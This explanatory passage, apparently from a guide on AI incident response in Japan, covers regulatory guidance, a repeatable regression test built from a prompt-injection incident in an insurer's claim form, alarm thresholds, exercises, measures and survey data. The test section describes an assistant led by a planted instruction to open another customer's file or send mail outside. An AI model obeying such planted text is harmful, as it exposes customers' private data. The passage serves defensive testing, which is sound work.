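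Organisations can also learn from incidents elsewhere. デジタル社会推進会議幹事会 tells officials who run AI systems to check regularly for reported incidents, risk cases and vulnerability reports from model developers. It also suggests telling users about past faults and what the ministry did about them.

New official guidance may be another reason to revise the controls. 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *個人情報保護委、安全管理の「手法の例示」に多要素認証など追加へ* that the PPC has drafted changes to its examples of security measures. The changes include multi-factor authentication, fewer privileged accounts and a general ban on reusing passwords. Multi-factor authentication would have made the retailer's stolen editor account much harder to use, but it does little to protect an AI agent's account, since the agent is already logged in.

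### Turning an incident into a repeatable test

The insurer can keep the claim form as a test for every later version of the assistant:

1. **Save the conditions.** Record the form, the question, the system prompt, the model version, the retrieved documents and the tools.
2. **Remove the real data.** Invent a customer with a file of similar length and layout. Replace the attacker's address with one that the insurer controls.
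3. **Define failure by actions.** The test fails if the assistant opens another customer's file or asks to send a message outside. The wording of its answer doesn't matter.
4. **Check that the old version fails.** If the test never reproduces the incident, passing it later proves very little.
5. **Write variations.** Put the instruction in different places, languages and file types, and keep some variations from the engineers who make the repair.
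6. **Run it again** after any change to the model, prompt, tools or document sources.

Scoring the model and the surrounding software separately is helpful. The model may generate a request to send the forbidden e-mail in 10 of 100 runs, while the software blocks all 10. The customer is safe, but the insurer relies entirely on the software to block such messages. If even one message gets through, the release should stop, regardless of the average score.

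The model's score will vary by chance. If it normally obeys in 10% of runs and the insurer performs 100 independent runs a week, chance alone would produce 20 or more failures only about once in ten years, so 20 is a sensible alarm level. If an unannounced model change raised the true rate to 25%, one week's test would have about a 90% chance of triggering the alarm. A rise to 12% would usually go unnoticed, so the insurer needs more runs if small changes matter.

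### Exercises and measures

A tabletop exercise can test decisions with few resources. The organiser might announce at 5 p.m. on a Friday that the assistant has revealed a patient's medical details, that the provider can't identify the patient and that a journalist has called. The participants then have an hour to draft the preliminary report, decide what to stop and name the person who will sign. They often find that the only person with authority to sign can't be reached.

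A technical exercise tests whether the tools work. It can extend the stop-switch test, which uses a planted instruction, by also requiring staff to list the affected conversations. The provider should take part in some of these exercises, because a company drilling alone can't measure how long the provider takes to hand over its logs.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Time from the first bad output to detection | Incidents that nobody detected are missing |
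| Time to disable one tool | Staff may have known when the exercise would happen |
| Time to list everyone affected | The exercise may involve unusually tidy records |
| Share of agreed changes with evidence of completion | Teams may agree only to easy changes |
| Number of incidents with a repeated cause | Staff may describe the same cause differently |

The total number of incidents is a poor measure of improvement because it may rise when staff start reporting problems they used to ignore. Few companies have enough serious incidents in a year to show a trend, so timed exercises under similar conditions are more informative. If disabling a tool takes 140 minutes in March and 35 in September, with different people on duty, the procedure has probably improved.

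### How prepared organisations are

The survey evidence behind the Japanese guidance concerns information security in general. The Japan AI Safety Institute cites IPA's 2024 survey of small and medium-sized companies, which found that few had set up an emergency response system and procedures for security incidents. A company without any incident plan is unlikely to have one for its chatbot, but the survey doesn't show how many of the companies with procedures include AI in them or have rehearsed an AI incident.

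The institute also cites an estimate by the research company Forrester that incident response takes 10% to 15% of cybersecurity budgets. Spending is a weak guide to readiness, since a company can buy expensive monitoring and still not know who is allowed to switch off an AI agent at night.

The PPC's figures provide more recent, indirect evidence. In April 2026, businesses could not say how many people were affected in 5 of 166 preliminary reports of unauthorised access (3%). The share rose to 19% in September and 24% in early October. All these figures come from preliminary reports, so the rise is not simply because businesses had less time to investigate the later cases. Organisations may have struggled to investigate as attacks increased, but one breach at a shared supplier could also have produced many reports without this number. The figures cover all kinds of systems, not only AI services.
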